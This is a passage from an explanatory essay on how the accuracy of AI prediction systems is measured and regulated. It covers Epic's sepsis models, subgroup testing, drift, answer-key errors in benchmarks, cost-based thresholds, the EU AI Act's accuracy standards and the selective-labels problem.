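| Risk score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts to check per case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version is clearly better. The original, running silently on the same patients, had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and did worse at every site. But the sites still differ a great deal. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

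The AUROC also depends on what counts as one prediction. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. The last row of the table counts each score as a prediction, but the table's AUROCs are based on one prediction per hospital visit. When Wong and colleagues tested whether each score predicted sepsis in the next four hours, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86. These lower figures are probably more relevant to a nurse deciding whether to respond to an alert.

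The researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count available, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that hour in such cases. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If the model caught 60% of the rest, it gave warning in only about 42% of all sepsis cases there. The excluded patients were already very ill soon after arriving, so there would have been little time to warn anyone, but a hospital should not expect the model to help with them.

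The study did not measure whether the new version saves lives. All four sites had tuned it on their own patients, so the results do not apply to a hospital that skips this step. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Results for each group

Wong and colleagues also compared the model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Performance varied with how common sepsis was in a group, but they saw no major differences beyond that.

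Tests like this need many cases from every group. Oregon had 2,326 encounters with sepsis, but only 53 of them involved Black patients. If the model caught 32 of those 53, or 60%, the 95% interval would run from 47% to 72%. A test there could miss a substantial disadvantage for Black patients.

The groups get even smaller when a developer looks at combinations, such as older Black women. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that a test set can contain the right proportions of women and of Black patients and still have too few Black women. Two sexes, four ethnic groups and five age bands make 40 combinations. A test set with 200 melanomas would average five in each, far too few to measure sensitivity. A developer can collect more data or admit that she does not know how well the program works for some people.

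### Monitoring after release

A system's accuracy can change after release even if nobody changes the software, which is called drift. Patients may get older, a hospital may buy new cameras, or a new disease may cause symptoms that resemble those of an old one. Developers can check for drift before release by training on older data and testing on newer data, because the system will have to work on future cases. If they split the data at random across years, they will not see the drift. In 14 datasets with genuine dates, Roth found that random splitting made the AUROC look about 0.023 higher on average.

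After release, someone has to keep comparing predictions with outcomes, and it can take a long time to detect a drop in accuracy. Suppose a clinic sees 20 melanomas a year and the program's sensitivity drops from 90% to 80%. The program will find about 16 a year instead of 18. But at 90% sensitivity it would still find 16 or fewer in about one year out of eight, so the clinic could not be sure anything had changed. It may also take years to discover a missed melanoma. A sudden change in how many patients the program flags is easier to notice, although the clinic would then have to find out whether the patients or the program had changed.

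Using a system can also change the data that people check it against. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and tests for infection. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis at their sites after the new version arrived, which is reassuring but does not rule out the problem.

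Pan and colleagues argue that test results apply only to the exact configuration tested, so a developer who changes the model, its instructions or its tools should retest whatever the change affects. They also point out that calculating a failure rate requires the number of uses as well as the number of failures. Ten reported errors would be alarming after 100 uses but impressive after ten million. However, companies rarely publish how often people use their systems.

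It is not always clear who is responsible for monitoring. One CSIRO scientist interviewed by Sanderson and colleagues said of a finished system, "Whether the [system] works in 10 years, it's not under our control". But a hospital that buys a program may assume the developer is still monitoring it.

### Errors in the answer key

The answer keys used to measure accuracy can be wrong. τ-bench, for example, tests AI agents on simulated customer service, including airline tasks in which they change bookings and issue refunds. Rabanser and colleagues report that another team found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions.

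Rabanser and colleagues compared agents' results on the full set with their results on the 26 sound tasks. All the agents had significantly higher measured accuracy on the sound tasks. Calibration improved too, because a faulty key makes a good agent look overconfident. Suppose an agent is 95% confident about each of 100 tasks and gets 95 right. If the key marks 20 of its correct answers wrong, the agent will score 75% and its confidence will look 20 points too high. The agents' consistency across repeated runs did not reliably improve.

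The team removed the faulty tasks instead of repairing them, which weakens the comparison. The remaining tasks may be easier, and this could explain some of the gain. With fewer tasks, the score is also less precise. An agent that solves 20 of 26 tasks scores 77%, with a 95% interval of about 58% to 89%. Running the same tasks again would show how consistent the agent is, but not how it would do on other tasks.

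Errors in the answer key also limit how high a system can score by answering correctly. If the key is wrong for 20 of 100 questions, a system that answers every question correctly will score 80%. A system that scores 90% must be reproducing some of the errors, most likely because it learned from the key. A small share of errors matters little when systems are right half the time, but it can decide the ranking when the best systems all score near the limit. Errors in the key also make rare mistakes hard to measure. If testers mislabel one case in 1,000, they cannot show that a system is wrong less than once in 10,000 cases.

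### Who does the checking

In most cases the developer checks its own system's accuracy. The EU's AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, although Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect a melanoma detector to need an outside assessment because it is also a medical device. Self-assessment is risky because the developer chooses the test data, the metric and which results to publish, but it can still be accurate. Epic's own tests of its second sepsis model gave an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, well within the range that Wong and colleagues later found.

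But hospitals could not have known this in advance, and they had received similar figures for the first version. Epic's figures for the new version were not easy to look up. Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from the company as their source for them.

A hospital can check a system without seeing how it works, using only its predictions and a record of what happened to the patients. The Michigan researchers tested a model this way because its design was a trade secret. Running the system silently for a few months, before anyone acts on its predictions, keeps alerts from influencing the outcomes. Yet Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without validating them. Small hospitals may have little choice, because one with 50 sepsis cases a year would need four years to collect 200, and the software would probably have changed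 by then.

Independent researchers can combine data from several hospitals, but their results tend to come late. The Michigan study appeared three years after the first sepsis model was released, and the four-site study about four years after the second. Hundreds of hospitals were already using each version when its study appeared.

Reporting standards make such studies easier to judge. Wong and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for reporting studies of clinical prediction models, including those that use machine learning. Kapoor and Narayanan think existing checklists do too little about leakage, and propose a "model info sheet" with 21 questions, in which researchers must argue that their model has none of the eight types of leakage. A checklist can remind researchers to look for duplicates, but a careless researcher can still write that there are none, and readers can confirm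 the answer only if they have the data.

Outsiders often do not check developers' accuracy claims. CSIRO scientists told Sanderson and colleagues that proprietary training data made it hard for outsiders to reproduce their results, and that clients might insist on approving publications. One suggested releasing synthetic data with similar statistical properties so that others could at least test the algorithms. Outsiders with access to the finished system can measure its errors on their own cases, but they usually cannot tell whether a published test set overlapped with the training data or how many versions the developer tried before reporting a score.

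A third party can prevent some of this by keeping the test set secret. Organisers of prediction competitions do this, so contestants cannot train on the answers. But secrecy also stops outsiders from looking for mistakes in the answer key. The team that found the errors in τ-bench, for example, needed to see its tasks. An organiser could reduce this problem by paying a second team to check the answers in private. It could also limit how often each developer can submit a system, since repeated attempts would let developers tune even to a secret test.

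Regulators can demand documents that researchers and customers never see. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that outside assessors may have limited access and resources, and that a single combined score makes it hard to tell which errors a developer was willing to accept. An official who saw only an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for Epic's first sepsis model would have had little reason to object, and would have had to ask how Epic decided which patients had sepsis to see the problem.

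## How accurate is accurate enough?

Whether hospitals should use Epic's sepsis model depends on how much harm its errors do and how patients would fare without it, as well as on how often it is wrong. Philosophers of science debated a similar question in the 1950s about how much evidence a scientist needs before accepting a hypothesis.

### Inductive risk

In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgements in their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner compared the claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Most people would want much stronger evidence about the drug. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting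 a hypothesis "inductive risk".

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, instead of accepting or rejecting it, and let other people decide what to do. In one of his examples, someone who plans to give a batch of polio vaccine to children needs to be surer that it is safe than someone who plans to give it to animals. No single standard of acceptance suits both people, but a scientist can give them both the same probability.

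Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%. Jeffrey answered that being 99% confident of something is different from accepting a further claim about one's confidence. He may be right, but a scientist still has to decide when she has checked her figure well enough to publish it.

In 2000 Heather Douglas pointed out that inductive risk also arises much earlier in research. In one of her cases, the study of whether dioxins cause cancer, pathologists had to judge whether slides of rat livers showed tumours, and they disagreed about the same slides. Counting doubtful slides as cancerous makes the chemical look more dangerous, while counting them as healthy makes it look safer. Any probability later calculated from the slides depends on these judgements.

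The same happens when pathologists label borderline biopsies for a melanoma program, or when a developer discards blurred photographs. Jeffrey's division of labour is still useful if the program gives calibrated probabilities to a hospital that can choose its own cut-off. It is less useful to someone with a phone app that says only "low risk" or "see a doctor", because the developer has chosen the cut-off for every user.

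### From costs to a threshold

The cut-off follows from the costs of the two errors. Let p be the probability that a mole is a melanoma, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Then

expected cost of flagging the mole = (1 − p) × C_FP

expected cost of not flagging it = p × C_FN

Flagging is better when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to

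p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing a melanoma is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should refer any patient whose probability of having one is above 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. She will therefore refer a patient with a 2% chance of melanoma, although that patient almost certainly doesn't have it. Most of her referrals may be false alarms even if she has set the threshold correctly.

For a defendant awaiting trial, a false alarm may instead be worse than a miss. If a court thinks that detaining someone who would not reoffend is ten times as bad as releasing someone who would, it should detain only people whose risk is above 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%. If the riskiest defendants a program can identify have a 60% chance of reoffending, the court could never use the program to justify detaining anyone, even if its scores were perfectly calibrated.

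The rule depends on accurate probabilities. If a program overstates every risk threefold, a patient it gives a 1.5% chance of melanoma has only a 0.5% chance, and flagging her does more expected harm than not flagging her (0.995 units against 0.5). Correct decisions usually do some harm too. If treating a melanoma does 20 units of harm, finding one prevents a net 80 units instead of 100, and the threshold rises to 1 ÷ 81, or about 1.2%.

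Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that a single ratio for the relative importance of the two errors assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health system, which is ethically controversial. A defender of the formula can reply that every cut-off implies such a ratio. A clinic that refers only patients with a risk above 5% is acting as if a miss were 19 times as bad as a false alarm. This is a good reason to discuss the ratio openly, but the clinic may not hold that view, since it may have chosen 5% because it has too few dermatologists to see anyone else.

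### Net benefit

A threshold tells a doctor what to do with one patient. To judge a whole program, medical researchers often calculate its net benefit, a measure that Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed in 2006:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here n is the number of people and t is the threshold probability. The last term, t ÷ (1 − t), equals the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a false negative. If missing a melanoma is 100 times as bad as a false positive, 100 false positives cancel out the benefit of finding one melanoma.

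The main advantage of net benefit is that it compares a program with the two simplest alternatives, referring nobody and referring everybody. The table makes this comparison for the invented program with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, in the general population (20 melanomas per 10,000 people) and at the specialist clinic (2,000 per 10,000). Each figure is the number of melanomas found per 10,000 people, minus the deduction for false alarms.

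| | General population, miss 10 times as bad | General population, miss 100 times as bad | Clinic, miss 10 times as bad | Clinic, miss 100 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refer people the program flags | −32 | 13 | 1,760 | 1,796 |
| Refer everybody | −978 | −80 | 1,200 | 1,920 |

The program's sensitivity and specificity are the same in all four columns, but it is the best option in only two. In the general population, it is again better not to screen anyone if a miss is only ten times as bad as a false alarm. At the clinic, if a miss is 100 times as bad, it is better to examine every patient, whatever the program's result, because 200 of the 7,800 patients it clears have melanoma. That is a risk of 2.6%, well above the 1% threshold for examining a patient.

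A developer could respond by lowering the program's cut-off for use at the clinic, which would catch more melanomas but also cause more false alarms. Researchers therefore usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, so that people who weigh missed cancers and false alarms differently can each look up the result at their own threshold. The method still treats the five-hundredth unnecessary referral as no worse than the first, although by then the waiting list may be delaying treatment for people who have cancer.

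### Compared with what?

Beating both simple alternatives shows only that a program is better than having no way to tell patients apart. A regulator could instead compare it with current human practice, the best available system, or an absolute limit on harm, and a program can meet one of these standards and fail another.

Suppose a new program finds 88% of melanomas. An average dermatologist finds 85%, the best dermatologist finds 95% and general practitioners find 60%, all with the same rate of false alarms. The program is accurate enough if it only has to match an average dermatologist, but not if it has to match the best one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think the required accuracy depends on the program's role. If it replaces a dermatologist's yearly check-ups of high-risk patients, it should do better than dermatologists. A lower standard may be enough if the program only supports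 general practitioners who see everyone else.

They add that a triage program, which decides who sees a specialist first, may even be acceptable if it is less accurate than the existing procedure. But people also have reasons to demand more of software than of a doctor, such as possible bias and the difficulty of contesting its decisions. When nobody has done the task before, there is no human practice to compare the software with, so someone has to judge directly whether the potential harms are acceptable.

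Comparing the program with the best available system raises the standard over time. If a competitor's program finds 93% of melanomas, a hospital that can afford either has little reason to choose the one that finds 88%. But a ban on the weaker program would hurt patients in places where the alternative is a general practitioner who finds 60%.

A regulator that sets an absolute limit on errors can end up banning programs that are more accurate than the alternative. It might, for example, allow at most one missed melanoma for every 10,000 people examined. If 0.2% of them have melanoma, the program that finds 88% of cases would miss 2.4 and the competitor's program 1.4, so both would fail. General practitioners would miss eight, so banning both programs would leave more people untreated. Absolute limits make more sense where doing nothing is a real option, as with a program that identifies protesters,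 or where improving on a very poor existing practice would not be enough.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, as well as AI in certain products that already need an outside safety assessment. It is the only category with a direct duty of accuracy.

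The Act does not define accuracy, but the European Commission did when it asked Europe's standards bodies to work out the details. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) describes accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed. It distinguishes this from statistical accuracy, which it calls "one of several possible metrics". By this definition, the program that always answers "no" is inaccurate because it cannot detect melanoma, even though 99.8% of its answers are right.

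The definition also gives the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, some control over its own standard, because the provider states what the system is for. A company can sell the same program as a replacement for a dermatologist or as a way to prioritise referrals, and the second purpose requires less accuracy. EU guidance limits this freedom. Frohnapfel and colleagues explain that providers must also protect people under conditions of use they can reasonably anticipate. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, draft Commission guidelines state that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so a company cannot escape the duty by leaving the final decision to a person.

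The level of accuracy also has to reflect the "state of the art", so it depends partly on how well other systems perform. The Commission's request defines the term as technical capability that people accept as good practice, which need not include the latest experimental research. As good practice improves, a level of accuracy that was appropriate when one melanoma detector went on sale may be too low for a new one five years later.

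### Four choices

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divide the provider's decision into four choices: selecting metrics, balancing them, measuring them and setting thresholds. Each choice involves both a technical and a moral decision, and a provider can easily make the moral decision without noticing.

Providers decide which errors count when they choose metrics. The makers of a skin cancer detector might concentrate on false negatives, while Frohnapfel and colleagues expect a tool for filtering job applications to need special attention to disadvantages for protected groups. The Act requires providers to name and justify their metrics, but neither it nor existing standards specify which metric to use or how to justify it. A provider that writes "we chose statistical accuracy because it is widely used" has arguably met the letter of this requirement. But statistical accuracy counts a missed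 melanoma as no worse than a false alarm, and the provider may not realise it has made that judgement.

Balancing becomes necessary once there are several metrics. A provider that wants one number can use a general form of the F1 score, with a setting, β, for how much sensitivity matters:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × sensitivity ÷ (β² × precision + sensitivity)

The effect of β is hard to foresee. Suppose two programs examine the same people, 100 of whom have melanoma. The first finds 90 melanomas and raises 90 false alarms, and the second finds 80 and raises 20. The first finds ten more melanomas but raises 70 more false alarms, so anyone who thinks a miss is more than seven times as bad as a false alarm should prefer it. The first program scores 0.78 when β is 2 and 0.83 when β is 3, while the second scores 0.80 in both cases. A provider that set β to 2 because it cared more about missed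 cancers would select the program that misses twice as many, and an auditor who saw only the scores could not tell why.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that a provider that reports each metric separately still has to balance them, because it must decide how high each one needs to be.

The provider also has to estimate how uncertain its measured metrics are, most commonly by bootstrapping. From a test set of 2,000 cases, it draws 2,000 at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the sensitivity. It repeats this perhaps a thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results, which shows how much the figure might vary by chance. But if the test set contains no older Black women, redrawing it will never add any, and the range may look reassuringly narrow. The provider's choice of which characteristics the test set must reflect therefore also determines which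 groups' risks it can detect.

The provider then has to set thresholds, and a measured score alone rarely shows whether the system has met them. Suppose the minimum sensitivity is 85% and the program finds 90% of the melanomas in a test. If the test included only 20 melanomas, the true sensitivity could easily be below the minimum, but if it included 200, it probably isn't. A provider that looks only at the measured score would release the program after either test, while a more cautious one would release it only after the larger test. Small companies may find the cautious rule hard to meet because it requires more data.

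Requiring a minimum accuracy for every group is stricter still. If a program is accurate enough for all ten groups but has a 5% chance of failing each group's test through bad luck, it has only about a 60% chance of passing all ten, assuming the results are independent. A regulator can reduce this problem by requiring larger tests or allowing some margin for chance, but a margin also makes a program that really is worse for one group more likely to pass.

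### What providers have to write down

The Act sets no numerical threshold for accuracy, so it relies heavily on documentation. Providers must give national authorities a technical file that includes the metrics, the reasons for choosing them, the overall expected accuracy and the accuracy for specific persons or groups. They must also tell deployers, the organisations that use the system, what level of accuracy to expect. Deployers must follow the instructions and monitor the system's performance. Authorities can fine providers up to €15 million for breaking the rules on high-risk systems.

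A hospital could learn from such a file that a provider had treated a miss as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and decide whether it agreed. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues fear that providers will settle for superficial testing of the kind machine-learning researchers use to compare models. They want providers to record the moral judgement behind each metric as well as its statistical weight.

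A good reason to leave the level open is that a fixed minimum sensitivity of, say, 95% might rule out a useful triage program and still be too low for a program that replaces specialists. But without a number, a company can't easily tell in advance whether it has complied, and an authority that thinks a detector misses too many cancers will have to argue about what level is appropriate. EU product laws usually deal with this by stating the required result and leaving the technical details to standards.

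### The missing accuracy standard

Companies don't have to follow these standards, but they have a strong incentive to. Once the European Commission has reviewed a harmonised standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that any system complying with the standard meets the requirements it covers. The Commission explains that authorities then have the burden of proving otherwise.

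The standard for accuracy is late. The Commission's 2025 request covered ten areas, including accuracy, and set a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the decision. That request replaced one from 2023 that was already well behind schedule. In October 2025 the two standards bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, agreed to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gives the last quarter of 2026 as the target for the standards' availability.

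Accuracy and robustness were originally going to share one draft European standard, prEN 18229-2. A comment period on it closed on 6 January 2026, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a record from the Serbian standards institute. The standards bodies have since reorganised the series. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency. Accuracy now has its own document, prEN 18229-4. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a record from the German standards institute, dates the start of that project to 4 August 2026 and lists no draft. Papers from early 2026 that describe prEN 18229-2 as the accuracy standard are therefore out of date.

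The new document may not contain many numbers. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as a source of terminology, requirements and guidance that is not specific to any sector. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, who wrote before the change, expected the accuracy standard to tell providers how to choose and validate metrics but leave the moral choices to them. They note that European standards bodies usually avoid moral questions, and that experts in many fields don't agree on acceptable error rates. The Commission asked for more than this, requesting metrics and "suitably defined levels" for particular kinds of system where these are justified. Separate standards are under way for evaluating computer vision and language processing, but a standard for all computer vision would cover both melanoma detectors and cameras that count cars.

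Who writes the standards also matters, since even recommending one metric over another affects which errors providers try to avoid. In November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, asked the European Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The first harmonised standard for the AI Act has appeared in the Official Journal, but Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that it concerns quality management. A provider that follows the standard can show that its procedures are suitable, but not that its system is accurate enough.

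These delays helped postpone the law itself. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, and papers from early 2026, including the one by Frohnapfel and colleagues, still give that date. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has since changed it. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports a 16-month delay to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement. For AI in regulated products, which presumably includes a melanoma detector, the date is now 2 August 2028. In Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026), the legal consultant Andres Ojaver attributes the postponement partly to slow work on standards.

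### Accuracy in other laws

Other European laws on accuracy already apply, and they use the word differently. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" and the possible error rate of the software they use to moderate content. It sets no minimum and doesn't specify a metric. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) warns that platforms could choose whichever metric makes them look best. Hardly any posts are hate speech, so a platform that removed nothing would still have very high statistical accuracy.

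Wei and colleagues argue that the law should be read as requiring both precision and sensitivity, because the two kinds of error affect different rights. A false positive interferes with freedom of expression by removing a lawful post, and a false negative leaves discriminatory content online. Sensitivity is expensive to measure because hate speech is rare in a random sample. They propose using a classifier to sort posts by how likely they are to break the rules, then reading a larger share of the likely ones. This costs much less, and analysts can correct for the uneven sampling afterwards to keep the estimate unbiased.

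Under the accuracy principle of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations must keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. They must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are wrong for the purpose they serve, and a person can demand that an organisation correct an error about her. A customer whose bank record shows a default that never happened is entitled to have it corrected, even if 99.9% of the bank's records are accurate.

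The GDPR's accuracy principle is harder to apply to predictions. Suppose a bank records that a customer has a 70% chance of defaulting, and she repays the loan in full. The record was not necessarily inaccurate, because 30% of the people with that score should repay. She would have a stronger complaint if the bank had recorded her as "a defaulter" or had based the score on someone else's debts. The principle therefore deals mainly with wrong inputs and with guesses recorded as facts. A bank could satisfy it with a model that predicts badly, if the data were right and the bank labelled the results as estimates. The GDPR's non-binding introduction goes further, saying that organisations that profile people should use appropriate statistical procedures and minimise the risk of errors.

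Medical-device law comes closest to setting a test for whether a system is accurate enough. In the EU, a manufacturer must show that its device performs as intended and that the remaining risks are acceptable when weighed against the benefits to patients. A sensitivity of 88% may therefore be acceptable for a disease that doctors would otherwise find late, but unacceptable for one that a cheap blood test detects reliably. In the United States, manufacturers bring many devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, so the existing product becomes the standard.

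Before they test a new method, medical researchers also commonly decide how much worse than the existing one it can be and still be acceptable. The 20% margin in the Swedish breast cancer screening trial, for example, allowed for about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. People may disagree about whether a large reduction in radiologists' workload justifies that many, but they can see what the researchers were prepared to accept. The AI Act does not require providers to state a margin in this form.

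A margin like this can grow if each new system only has to be compared with the previous one. Suppose the first AI system has 20% more interval cancers than radiologists working without AI, and the second is allowed up to 20% more than the first. The second system could then pass its trial with 44% more interval cancers than the radiologists. Regulators can prevent this by still comparing new systems with the original practice, or by adding a fixed, absolute limit.

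## When is there no ground truth to check a prediction against?

A limit on missed cancers is useful only if someone finds out which cancers a program missed. Many predictions are never checked this way. The outcome may be years away, or a decision may prevent anyone from seeing it. Experts may disagree about the right answer, or the records may contain only a rough substitute for it. The prediction may change the outcome, and some answers are too difficult for anyone to check. Developers can publish an accuracy figure in all these situations, but it measures something different in each.

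### The outcome lies in the future

Suppose a program predicts who will have a heart attack within ten years, and it flags 200 of 1,000 people. Two years later, 30 of the flagged people and 10 of the others have had a heart attack. The program was right about the 30 and wrong about the 10, but the other 960 predictions can't be checked yet. Its final accuracy could in theory be anywhere from 3% to 99%. The extremes are implausible, but ruling them out requires knowledge from outside the test, such as how common heart attacks were in earlier decades.

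Developers usually avoid waiting for outcomes by testing on old records. If a program that makes ten-year predictions is released in 2026 with a tested accuracy of 90%, its predictions were correct for 90% of test patients whose ten years began in 2016 or earlier. That is good evidence about today's patients only if there has been little drift since then.

Waiting will eventually show whether the program's predictions are accurate, provided the program stays the same. A CSIRO scientist who works on autonomous systems told Sanderson and colleagues that systems that change over time are especially hard to assess, and asked, "when do you have a complete assessment really?" If the developer of the heart program updates it every year, nobody will ever have ten years of results for the version in use.

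### The decision hides the outcome

A lender cannot find out, however long it waits, whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, describes this difficulty. "Labels" are the recorded outcomes that programs learn from and that testers score them against. In the paper's example, a court learns whether a defendant returns for her hearing only if a judge releases her. Garg, Balachandar and Pierson give two more examples: lending, and medical testing, where doctors see results only for the patients they decide to test.

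Suppose a lender predicts that 600 of 1,000 applicants will repay. It approves them and refuses the other 400. Of the 600, 60 default, so the lender was right about 540 people. Its accuracy on all 1,000 depends on how many of the refused applicants would have defaulted:

| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 400 | 540 | 54% |
| 40 of 400 | 580 | 58% |
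| 200 of 400 | 740 | 74% |
| 360 of 400 | 900 | 90% |
| 400 of 400 | 940 | 94% |

The lender knows that 90% of the people it approved repaid, but it has no basis for claiming that its predictions are 90% accurate. That would be true only if 90% of the applicants it refused would have defaulted.

The lender also learns about only one kind of mistake. It loses money on a bad loan, but it never finds out that a refused applicant would have repaid. Courts find out about released defendants who fail to appear, but not about detained defendants who would have appeared. These unrecorded mistakes harm the applicants and defendants, who cannot prove that the prediction was wrong.

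The same gap makes it hard to test a new decision system. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that the data for evaluating a new system come from the one it is supposed to improve. If a new program would approve 100 applicants whom a lender's staff refused, the lender's records don't show whether those 100 would have repaid their loans.

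To narrow the range between 54% and 94%, researchers have to make an assumption about the refused applicants, for example that they would have behaved like approved applicants with the same income, debts and payment history. This assumption fails if loan officers also reacted to something outside the records, such as an evasive answer in an interview. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such factors leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

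Researchers also need approved applicants of every kind for comparison. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is rarely realistic, because the people experts find easiest to refuse never appear in the data. If the lender has never approved anyone with two bankruptcies, its records cannot show how often such people repay. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives single estimates only by assuming both that every kind of applicant was sometimes approved and that decision-makers knew nothing beyond the records. If they may have known more, it offers a range instead, and only for some measures of error.

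### Selective labels in heart diagnosis

A program that learns from selective labels may pick up a pattern that exists only among the people someone chose to test. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied this in programs that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The programs look for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart. Confirming it requires an invasive test called catheterisation, so doctors test only patients they already suspect of having it.

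Some forms of the illness show clearly on an ECG, while others can occur with a normal one. When the ECG is normal, a doctor will usually order the invasive test only if something else worries her, such as the patient's symptoms or a blood result. People with normal ECGs who get the test are therefore much more likely to be ill than those who don't.

In an invented example, doctors test 90% of people with abnormal ECGs, whether or not they are ill. Among people with normal ECGs, they test half of those who are ill and 1% of those who are not:

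| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| People who are ill | 200 (2%) | 100 (10%) |
| Tested people who are ill | 100 of 198 (51%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Untested people who are ill | 100 of 9,802 (1%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |

Among tested patients, those with normal ECGs are about five times as likely to be ill as those with abnormal ones. A program that learned this pattern would do well when evaluated on similar patients. Among untested people, those with normal ECGs are only a tenth as likely to be ill as those with abnormal ones, so the program would wrongly rank them as higher risk.

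Schubert and colleagues found signs of such a reversal in records from the emergency department of an urban hospital. They trained three programs on patients who had undergone catheterisation, to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. On similar patients, the programs' AUROC was 0.74 to 0.77. The team then scored patients from 65,854 emergency visits that led to neither catheterisation nor a stress test, and compared the scores with major heart events over the next 30 days. The AUROC was 0.38 to 0.48. A figure below 0.5 means that patients with higher scores tended to have fewer of these events.

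The two sets of figures are not directly comparable because they measure different outcomes. A missed case of acute coronary syndrome does not always lead to a major heart event, and such events can have other causes. But the programs also did worse than chance at predicting deaths, which would be surprising if they were a useful measure of risk.

The team also trained programs on patients from a hospital in Chongqing, China, each to recognise a different diagnosis. A program trained to recognise heart attacks caused by a blocked artery had an AUROC of 0.71 for major heart events in the untested emergency patients. One trained to recognise unstable angina, which can occur without any change in the ECG, had an AUROC of 0.31. Among the tenth of patients it scored lowest, 34.3% had a major heart event within 30 days, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it scored highest.

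Schubert and colleagues attribute the difference to how well an ECG can reveal each illness. The way they labelled the patients may also have contributed. When they trained the program to recognise unstable angina, they counted patients with heart attacks as negative cases, so the program probably learned to give low scores to ECGs with signs of a heart attack.

In a simulation, the researchers could not prevent the reversal by correcting for selection with the ECG alone. They needed the true probability that doctors would test each patient, which depended partly on information outside the ECG. Hospitals do not normally know this probability. The reported AUROC of 0.77 therefore measures how well the program ranks patients whom doctors already suspect of having the illness, and excludes patients nobody suspects, who might benefit most from a warning.

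### Experts disagree about the answer

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues chose melanoma detection as their example partly because developers can compare a program's answers with "gold-standard" labels from people. They note that many other tasks are more complicated. Even in medicine, experts can disagree about the same evidence, as the pathologists did about the rat livers in Douglas's dioxin case.

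Suppose a developer asks three pathologists to label 100 difficult biopsies and uses the majority's answer as the ground truth. They all agree on 70 biopsies and split two to one on the other 30. Her program matches the majority on all 70 and on 20 of the 30, so she reports an accuracy of 90%. If the unanimous answers are correct, the program's real accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 100%, depending on which of the 30 split cases the dissenting pathologist got right. The 90% measures agreement with this panel, and another panel might produce a different figure for the same program.

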